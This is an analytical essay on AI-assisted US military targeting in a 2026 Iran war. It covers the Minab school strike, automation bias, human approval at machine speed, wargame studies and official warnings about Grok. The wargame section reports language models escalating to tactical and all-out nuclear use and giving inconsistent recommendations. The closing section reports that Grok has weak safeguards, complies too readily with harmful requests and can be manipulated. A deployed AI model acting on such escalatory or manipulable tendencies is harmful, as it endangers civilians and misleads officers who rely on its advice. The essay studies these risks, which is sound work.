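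The AI industry calls its most advanced models "frontier" models, so the "frontier workflows" probably used a language model. Stanley did not say which model they used or what they did, and Claude is a frontier model too. He listed targeting among the missions that Grok supports through Maven and other systems, along with intelligence, readiness and recruitment.

Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) notes that he also gave no dates for the 96 hours. The first four days of the campaign fit best. Two thousand targets in four days is 500 a day, well above the campaign's average, and Bloomberg's figures show about 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 2,000 by 5 March. A surge later in March could also fit. Daily figures from Central Command would settle the question.

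An official who knowingly lies in a sworn statement risks prosecution, so it deserves more weight than a press release. But Stanley's sentence is vague. It would be true if Grok had ranked the targets, and arguably also if Grok had only summarised reports for the staff who ranked them. The government also had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable, because it wanted to keep xAI's turbines running.

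The court also had little reason to examine the claim. The government argued that it had a right to end the case for any reason, and that a judge should not review its reasons. If the court accepted that argument, nobody would need to question Stanley about what each model did. Stanley's argument was also mostly about the future. He warned that many of the department's tools would suffer if it could not deploy and upgrade Grok, and that demand for the model would probably jump in a conflict. Both warnings could be true even if Grok did very little in Iran.

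### Which model was running

There is more evidence that Claude was used in the first days of the war. On 3 March, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in the attack despite Trump's order. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces hit that many targets that day, so the Post's claim may be about the whole list, or people repeating the two counts may have mixed them up. According to L'Orient Today, the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude for the war.

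Claude had also been in place longer. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring the model to classified networks. Axios reports that the military used it, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael recalled that Anthropic's questions after the raid made him realise the department might depend on one supplier with no alternative.

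It would have been hard for Grok to take over in five days. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one AI model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but that presumably applies to models already approved for the network. Michael later recalled that he could not "turn on a few other models that easily", because connecting them to protected systems takes a lot of work. Stanley's own declaration refers to the "enormous resources required for initial certification". xAI may have done some of that work before it signed, but none of these remarks suggests that Grok was ready to run targeting for a major war on 28 February.

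Other statements also suggest that the change was slow. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably" work with other language models in the future. Stanley's estimate of 17 March implies that work on replacing Claude would not have started until after the 38 days of strikes. Some users left sooner. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that a Marine colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. But a decision to stop using Claude doesn't show that Grok had replaced it. Even after SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had reached agreements for classified networks, CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would become available in Maven.

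At least three explanations could reconcile these accounts. Grok may have joined Claude in Maven partway through the campaign, and Stanley's 96 hours may fall in that later period. Grok may have handled some tasks from the start without reporters noticing. Or Stanley may have used results from workflows that ran mainly on Claude to illustrate the value of a system that ran on Grok by June. The last explanation seems the most likely if the 96 hours were the first four days of the campaign, because it doesn't require Grok to have been installed unusually quickly.

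Claude was probably the main language model in Maven when the war began, and Grok was in use there by 15 June. Stanley's statement is some evidence that Grok also helped during Epic Fury. No public evidence links either model to a particular target. Logs showing which model answered each request and when would settle much of this, but the Pentagon has not released any.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Middle East Eye gives 156, including 120 schoolchildren.

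The site had once been a military facility. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that the building had been partitioned off and turned into a school long before the strike. A preliminary US military investigation found that American databases still classed the site as an active military one, and that Central Command officers had used obsolete data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Washington Times (2026).

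A fuller Pentagon review has taken much longer. It opened in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that an intelligence review had been slow to start. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October. Outsiders know of them mainly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg for a September story and blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

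*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of US reporting on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the errors that led to the strike on an Iranian primary school. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Seven years later, some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

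Trump publicly blamed Iran for the Minab strike before his government's investigation was nearly finished, according to Erfan. Yet officials involved in the review said that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the US was responsible. The US had not publicly accepted responsibility by 20 September. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

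The best-supported cause is the outdated database record. The preliminary investigation and the later accounts agree on it, and the satellite images show that the record was wrong. People made the mistake years before the war began, and officers working without AI could have relied on the same record and attacked the same building.

The evidence that AI contributed is weaker but still substantial. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, and officials who took part in the review described overreliance on the software. These claims come from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has not published the findings behind them. "Recommended" is also ambiguous. Maven might have picked out the building from images and other data, or it might have ranked a site already on a list of military facilities. Ranking would be a smaller role, but it could still have made an old entry look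 like a current finding.

Some staff apparently expected Maven to catch old data, but its maker did not regard that check as the software's job. The absence of a warning is mildly reassuring only if the program checks for outdated records, and the screen looks the same whether or not it does.

Blaming a language model is a further step. Claude was reportedly helping to prioritise targets in Maven that day, so it might have handled the school's record, but this is inferred from the timing. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target. Stanley's declaration in June named none of the 2,000 targets, so it does not resolve their question. If the 96 hours were the opening four days, the school may be among those targets, but that would not show that Grok had any part in choosing it.

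David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and his view fits the military's general account of how it approves strikes. The software could still be at fault, however, because a person can make the final decision based on a bad recommendation.

The evidence also does not show whether the strike would have happened without AI. The geographer Craig Jones told Angelo that people make such errors with or without AI, but AI multiplies them. In Minab, the number of targets may have mattered more than any single recommendation. An analyst with time to look at a recent satellite image could have seen the football pitch. But with about 1,000 targets to strike in a day and fewer people working on civilian protection, it was less likely that anyone would look.

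Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compared every target's record with recent images might well have detected a football pitch at a supposed military base, and it could check thousands of sites this way. But it could not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had first connected it to the system that held the note.

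## Whether approving a machine's plan amounts to control

According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper said that humans make the final decisions in the strikes on Iran, but also that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. A person who approves a machine's plan in seconds may not be deciding very much.

Officials treat a person's approval of a machine's plan as control. Critics reply that approval can become a formality, and that a decision-support system then works in practice much like an autonomous weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that both kinds of system affect people's role in targeting decisions, although the law and most public debate treat them separately.

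One test of control is whether the person would have stopped the strike if the machine's proposal had been wrong. If an officer would have approved an attack on a truck whether it carried a missile or drinking water, her approval makes her answerable for the strike but does not give her control over it. Control is also a matter of degree, since the same officer might catch most mistakes about vehicles but miss most mistakes about buildings.

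### What a real approval needs

To pass that test, a person needs enough time, some information that does not come from the machine, the ability to judge that information, and real freedom to refuse.

An officer may need only half a minute to check a radar that has been transmitting from the same hill for a year, but could need hours to check a house in a crowded street. Extra time helps little if the officer spends it rereading the record that caused the software's error.

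That is why independent information matters. An officer who compares Maven's recommendation with the database behind it has consulted only one source. A bill in the House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The idea is sound, but a non-AI source is not necessarily independent. A human analyst reading the obsolete file on the school in Minab would have repeated the mistake, while a separate program examining fresh satellite images might have caught it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, likewise traces the problem both to the AI's error rate and to procedures that depend on incomplete or outdated data.

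The ability to judge is harder to define. The Cove discusses the 90-second decision through a scene in which a commander receives a recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94. Even if the score is reliable, so that 94 of every 100 such recommendations are right, the commander still has to know what they are right about. The score may give the probability that an object is a certain type of truck, but not what the truck is carrying or who is standing beside it. The commander did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it.

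Officers' freedom to refuse a machine's plan depends on what happens to them when they do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which ought to make refusing easier. A headquarters that judges its staff by the number of targets they process can reverse that incentive. An officer who has to write a page to reject a target, but only press a button to accept one, will probably accept more targets.

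### The time available for each target

A thousand targets in 24 hours, roughly the first day's total in Iran, is one every 86 seconds. The 2,000 targets in 96 hours that Cameron Stanley described come to one every 2.9 minutes. These intervals are for the whole force, however, and reviewers work in parallel. A better measure is the amount of human attention available:

person-minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets

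If a 20-person targeting cell, the size used in the US Army's exercises, divided 1,000 targets among its members and each person worked 12 hours, they would have 14.4 minutes for each target (20 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000). That is ten times the 86-second figure.

It is also an upper limit, because a targeting cell has to choose weapons, plan around other aircraft and write orders as well as check identities. If the cell spent a quarter of its time checking identities, each target would get 3.6 minutes. If two people had to check every target separately, they would have to split the available time.

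Final approval is harder to divide among staff because few people may have the authority to give it. A commander who approved all 1,000 targets alone would have at most 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping or doing anything else. The short interval therefore reflects the actual time available per decision only when one person must approve the whole list.

A second sum concerns mistakes:

wrong strikes = targets × error rate × (1 − share caught)

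The error rate is the share of proposals that are wrong, and the share caught is the share of those wrong proposals that people reject. All values in this table are invented.

| Situation | Targets | Error rate | Share caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| Rushed review | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 40 |
| Better software, rushed review | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 8 |
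| Better software, rushed review, more targets | 5,000 | 1% | 20% | 40 |

Better software with a rushed review produces slightly fewer wrong strikes than worse software with a careful one. An army could therefore gain accuracy while losing control. That loss would matter if, for example, the enemy began disguising ordinary lorries as launchers. If the error rate then rose back to 5 per cent, the rushed reviewers would let through 40 wrong strikes instead of 8. In the last row, the army has used its better software to attack five times as many targets, which cancels the benefit of the lower error rate.

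The sums don't account for earlier work, and staff may have vetted many of the first day's targets months before the war. If they had already vetted 900 of the 1,000, the same 20 people would have 144 minutes for each of the remaining 100. The average also doesn't show how staff divide their attention between easy and hard cases.

The formula for errors uses a single number for the share of errors that reviewers catch, but that share depends on the kind of error. Reviewers with a live video feed may spot nearly every water tanker wrongly listed as a target, yet miss every building that an old database has mislabelled if they all rely on that database. One bad source can also put many wrong targets on the list at once. The number of wrong strikes is a poor measure of harm to civilians, because a wrong strike may kill nobody or a hundred people.

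### Experiments on automation bias

The share caught depends partly on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. People may act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some officers in the Minab case may have made the second kind of mistake, if they assumed Maven's records were up to date because it gave no warning. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from a machine that deserves more trust than their own judgement.

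The most relevant recent experiment compared future US Army officers with the public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Military Academy, and 236 completed the survey. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education. Each person tried to identify a military target in a hypothetical scenario, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Asking twice let the researchers see when the advice changed someone's mind, and whether it should have.

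The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and the researchers judged the cadets' trust in the algorithm to be better calibrated. This is encouraging for the Pentagon, since the academy teaches cadets about AI and most of its graduates become Army officers. But Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and those who volunteered for the experiment may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

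The cadets also took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. No superior was waiting for an answer, and no other targets were queued behind the one on the screen. Their result is therefore better evidence of how young officers weigh a machine's advice in a classroom than of how they would weigh it when reviewing their 800th target of the day.

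The public sample came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the US, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify aircraft with help from a human or AI adviser, which was described as either highly competent or less so. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the answers.

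Horowitz and Kahn justified testing members of the public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military staff to perform this task differently. The West Point results weaken that assumption, and so weaken the case for applying findings about the public directly to officers.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments with AI systems that give reasons for their advice, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answer and had reason to hurry. When experts did work that resembled their real jobs, researchers found much weaker bias or none. The review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its exact counts are uncertain, but the pattern is fairly clear.

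The same review notes that predictions may produce more automation bias than other tasks because predictions are harder. In targeting, recognising a missile launcher is closer to the easier tasks. Deciding whether a man with suspicious phone records poses an imminent threat is a prediction, and an officer has much less to check it against.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) write in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that people in high-stakes settings accept 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. If that were true of targeting, reviewers would catch only 20 to 40 per cent of errors. With 1,000 targets and a hypothetical error rate of 5 per cent, 30 to 40 wrong strikes would go ahead. But they take the range from earlier research, and a single range can't be right for both a pilot and an intelligence analyst.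 The experiments with experts also give good reason to doubt it as a general rule.

More accurate software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People who have seen 200 good recommendations in a row have little reason to study the next one closely. The army would get fewer bad proposals, but its operators would be more likely to approve each bad one.

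None of this research reproduces a wartime headquarters. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that developers' tests of AI models provide little evidence about hurried, high-pressure work in a hierarchy, or about people gradually losing the skills they need to check the machine. Horowitz and Kahn consider it well established that time pressure increases automation bias. If so, the cadets might do less well in war, though a classroom survey can't show how much less.

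### The conveyor-belt argument

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, think the problem is more fundamental than bias. In their essay for War Room, they challenge the common view that people and machines working together will outperform either alone. They argue that even if people have better judgement than machines, people can't use it in a kill chain that runs at machine speed.

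Staff who clear the target list have been compared to two workers in an old television comedy who have to wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. The workers fall behind and start hiding chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, concludes that the workers are keeping up, and orders the belt to run faster. A headquarters that checked only whether staff cleared the target list on time could make the same mistake.

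In the military version, sensors and autonomous weapons create more decisions than people can handle, so a bottleneck forms. Each delay makes the next decision more outdated. Asking for help doesn't work when everyone is overloaded, and military culture discourages giving up, so staff improvise.

Some commanders will bundle decisions, approving a package of targets without examining each one. Suppose 2 per cent of proposals are wrong and the errors are independent. A package of 50 then has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong target, and the commander who approves it would not know which. Hill and Gerras argue that bundling turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop, even if the military goes on using the first description.

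Others will defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission. They might lower the priority of certain decisions, let the software handle more of them alone, or switch from detailed evidence to a summary. The switch to a summary is easy to overlook because the person still approves every target, but the screen no longer shows the detail that would have exposed a mistake.

Hill and Gerras offer this as a prediction, with little evidence from actual war. They quote an Israeli user of the Lavender database who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military rejects such figures as baseless, according to The Cove. Kahn and colleagues also think it likely that early reports of seconds-long reviews were wrong, and that the main issue was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders chose to accept.

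Even if the user's account is accurate, it doesn't fit the conveyor belt comparison very well. He said he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled his day, he could have spent five minutes on each and finished in five hours. He may therefore have stopped looking because he trusted the system, or because nobody expected more of him. If so, slowing the pace would not have solved the problem.

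The argument also assumes that the staff can't control how much time they have. That may be true when enemy missiles are in the air, but it is less true when an attacker has a list of fixed buildings to strike and can usually postpone a doubtful one. Much of the time pressure in such a campaign comes from the pace the attacker chooses.

Critics of military AI can use the essay to argue for slower targeting, but Hill and Gerras draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect armies to adopt systems that can make lethal decisions without people, and suggest that an AI designed to limit risks to humans might make more compassionate choices than a person with a decision aid. They do not welcome this. But their case for such systems consists mostly of reasons to doubt people who decide in a hurry, which don't show that a machine is any better at telling a school from a barracks.

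### What a commander can answer for in 90 seconds

The Cove's article describes the same problem from an Australian commander's position. At 2.47 in the morning, she receives a strike recommendation from an AI model supplied by an allied country. The ally's intelligence staff have watched the target for 16 hours, but she has never met any of them. She has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her.

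No standard procedure covers the situation, so she invents one. She asks the lawyer whether they are applying the ally's standard or Australia's, then asks the allied intelligence staff a question. The strike goes well, but she thinks about it for six months. The author concludes that she was lucky to have invented the right process.

In 90 seconds the commander can confirm, and answer for, three things: that someone has checked the target by other means, that the lawyer has no objection and that the strike falls within her own country's rules. She can also refuse, as the author notes. She can't repeat 16 hours of surveillance or find a flaw in a model she has never examined. The people who did that work, approved the software and decided that 90 seconds would be enough must be responsible for those matters. Otherwise the commander becomes answerable for mistakes she had no means of finding.

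The article proposes five draft procedures for units to try:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about its data, and the commander acknowledges each one.
- Staff flag a target if the model has changed recently or its training data are doubtful.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal officer asks five questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
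- The unit reviews strikes afterwards and keeps a record of the model and the checks.

The second approver and the legal questions add more control than the flag because they could stop a strike. The flag expressly does not stop a strike, but it changes the paperwork and may trigger a later review. That can help prevent the next mistake, but it does not protect the people at the current target.

The legal questions also have to fit into the lawyer's 30 seconds, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. This could work if staff had prepared the answers during the 16 hours of surveillance, but otherwise the lawyer would have to guess. One of the questions is what the commander would ask if she had ten more seconds. If the answer is a good one, it might be best to take the ten seconds.

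The article suggests trying all five, so there are no results yet on whether they catch errors or only lengthen a hurried conversation.

### The hearing of 16 September

These doubts reached Congress on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice listed the erosion of meaningful human control over "life-and-death decisions" among the growing concerns. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

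The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. The hearing is therefore good evidence of what informed critics fear, but it could not establish how Central Command's staff reviewed their targets.

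The organisations behind such warnings also want different things. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published in June with other groups and individuals, calls on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the kill chain altogether. It argues that the technology is increasing the speed and scale of attacks and creating new risks for accountability. The House bill on verification would allow commanders to keep using AI-generated targets if they checked them. The choice between these positions depends largely on whether checks can work at the speeds armies want.

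Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that same month, describes armed forces using AI to help choose targets, decide on weapons and force, and judge how much civilian harm a strike may cause. The experiments on cadets and the public tested something close to choosing targets. An officer could be good at spotting a misidentified aircraft and still accept a bad estimate of how many people live next to a target.

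### Replies to the critics

Of the replies, training has the most direct experimental support, though the West Point comparison does not prove that it works. If people with a little knowledge of AI over-rely on it most, as Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests, a half-day course might make a sceptical officer too trusting. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that military academies go further. Commanders would have to record their reasoning in a form that others can examine, colleagues would practise challenging their decisions, and units would keep a way of working without the AI. A rule requiring written reasons would be hard to follow with only 86 seconds for each target.

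Vetting targets in advance is a stronger answer to the arithmetic on review time. It lets reviewers do the careful work before they are in a hurry, and armies did it long before AI. But targets can change after they are vetted. In the earlier example, if 900 targets were already vetted and 100 were new, the 20 reviewers could spend a minute comparing each old target with a recent image and still have 135 minutes for each new one. This kind of check would have suited Minab. It helps less with trucks that appear at dawn, which no one could have vetted individually beforehand.

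Sampling would mean examining some of the machine's proposals very thoroughly instead of all of them briefly. If the 20 people spent an hour on each of 50 targets chosen at random, they would still have 12 minutes for each of the other 950. But even if all 50 were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so more than 50 of the remaining targets could be wrong. Sampling is a good way to discover that a system has gone badly wrong and should be switched off, but it gives nobody control over a particular strike. The experiments described here did not test sampling.

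Limits on the area and type of target give people more control over autonomous weapons and leave a reviewer of a machine's proposals with less to get right. That control is real, but it covers a category of strikes rather than each one. Long experience with air defences supports such limits, but it includes failures in which even a narrow task needed someone able to doubt the machine. In 2003, two accidents involving the US Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn recount that the system's automated tracking and identification failed, and that established practice favoured the automatic settings.

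The last reply is that people make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More trust in the machine would have saved the passengers, but more doubt might have prevented the Patriot deaths, so an instruction either to trust or to distrust the software would have failed in one of the two cases.

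Supporters of AI targeting add that software can reduce the workload of tired staff. The retired US general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favoured using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants policymakers to act on autonomous weapons, accepts that there is a serious case for AI-enabled autonomy in the military. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports the claim that such tools may improve commanders' situational awareness and reduce their mental burden.

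Opinio Juris answers that the machine's error rate shouldn't be compared with a person's, because the two produce the result together. The relevant comparison is between a staff using AI at the pace it encourages and a staff without AI working at its own pace. That comparison would have to include total wrong strikes as well as the error rate, since the staff using AI will probably attack more targets. The cadets' survey compared one adviser with another on a single identification, and the Air Force's experiments measured whether plans were workable, so neither can show which staff would kill fewer people by mistake.

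## Whether language models can be trusted with military advice

The experiments on automation bias mostly involved advice about identifying objects. Language models can also advise on what to do about those objects, which is closer to the future El Español warned of, where AI directs strategy.

How close a language model comes to making a military decision depends on the task it is given. It can answer questions, draft options, rank them or choose one. An officer tracking a missile truck that has left a warehouse might ask the model which other vehicles have left there this week, then ask for three ways to stop the truck, and then ask which of the three is best. The model would be choosing only if it issued the order itself.

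The Pentagon uses language models for the first two jobs, through the assistants in Maven. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) says the US government was already using such models to suggest courses of action. The evidence on ranking is less clear. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists prioritising courses of action among the functions of Maven's tools, but software other than a language model could do that, and CSIS says a separate algorithm ranks weapons. The Washington Post reported that Claude helped to prioritise targets in Iran. Officials say that people make all the choices, but the order of the options can still shape strategy, as the order of a target list can.

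### Nuclear crises in simulation

Most research on how language models handle strategy has them play governments in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models this way. All five escalated at first, and there were rare cases of violent or nuclear action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common, and that Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025.

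At King's College London, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities.
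2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it would do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

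| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

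GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. Payne concludes that a model may look restrained in one setting and be dangerous in another. This matters for targeting because staff often work under time pressure. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline, and he accepts that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern firmly.

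The scoring is a bigger problem. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. In response to a related criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models, Payne notes that each model played both sides and kept its own style. That is a fair answer about the setting, but the scoring was the same whichever side a model played.

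### From playing a leader to advising one

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked language models for recommendations in 151 nuclear policy scenarios, with real countries as the decision-makers. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote the scenarios. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

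Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Threats appeared in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games with a deadline, which lasted 11 turns on average, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. With a 2 per cent chance of doing so on each turn, it would have used them in only about one game in five. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed as well as the role, but it is still a good reason not to predict what a model would recommend to a general from how it plays a president.

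These experiments also differ from real advice because the models had to choose from a fixed list. A staff officer can recommend waiting for more information or consulting an ally, but Jensen and colleagues' list included neither. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it in 12 of 64 answers on crises and 28 of 72 on other subjects. The models that picked it usually then combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

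*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A game can therefore show what a model would do without its refusals, but not what it would tell an officer who asked it directly. The game results may be more relevant to the Pentagon, which wants models that seldom refuse.

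A model's instructions and settings also affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding a short instruction to think about ways to de-escalate cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut it by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

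Their results are encouraging about whether models can be controlled, but the tests covered only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that always gave way would have scored well. The results also mean that whoever writes a model's standing instructions can change its advice considerably, and the officer who reads the advice may never see those instructions.

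Payne's games also let the model act without human review. In a headquarters, planners can reject a model's suggestion, combine it with their own ideas or ask for the reasoning behind it. Their review might filter out extreme proposals, but a confident recommendation might also sway them. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of models on human decisions to future research.

A business study offers weak evidence that a model won't necessarily encourage a reckless boss. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised an executive who proposed to keep investing in the same division of a company. It supported the proposal in only 28 of 500 cases after good results, and in none of 500 after bad ones. But the finding may not apply to a missile crisis, which is very different from an investment decision.

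The most worrying result for military advice may be how often the answers changed. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore receive very different recommendations, each with a clear rationale.

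An officer who asks the model a question only once can't see that its answers vary, while asking five times would at least reveal this. But consistency alone is not enough to justify trusting a model. Of the eight models, Gemini was the most consistent in crises and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons.

### The warnings about Grok

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested Grok. Much of the public evidence about its fitness for government work comes from officials, most of them anonymous, who opposed or questioned its use. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* reported their concerns on 27 February 2026, four days after news of xAI's agreement on classified systems.

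In a classified review in November 2024, the National Security Agency found security problems in Grok that other models, including Claude, did not have. The findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office also declined to pursue it. According to the Journal's sources, the data behind the model was hard to trace, its safeguards were weak, and xAI had not tried hard enough to find flaws by attacking its own system.

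Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned in February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. His team had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety and whether it met government ethics standards.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, also had doubts about Grok. Its AI team wrote that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra safeguards Grok too readily complied with requests it should have refused. FedScoop reported that the agency was still reviewing Grok when it launched USAi, a site where federal staff can try different models. Months later, the Journal found xAI's logo on the site but no xAI model.

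These concerns are not equally relevant to military advice. A chatbot that helps a stranger plan a crime endangers the public, but an army needs a model that will discuss attacks. The GSA's finding would matter more if the same compliance made Grok agree with an officer who had misidentified a truck. *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants to bar Grok from federal use, says that GSA officials also thought Grok was susceptible to manipulation.

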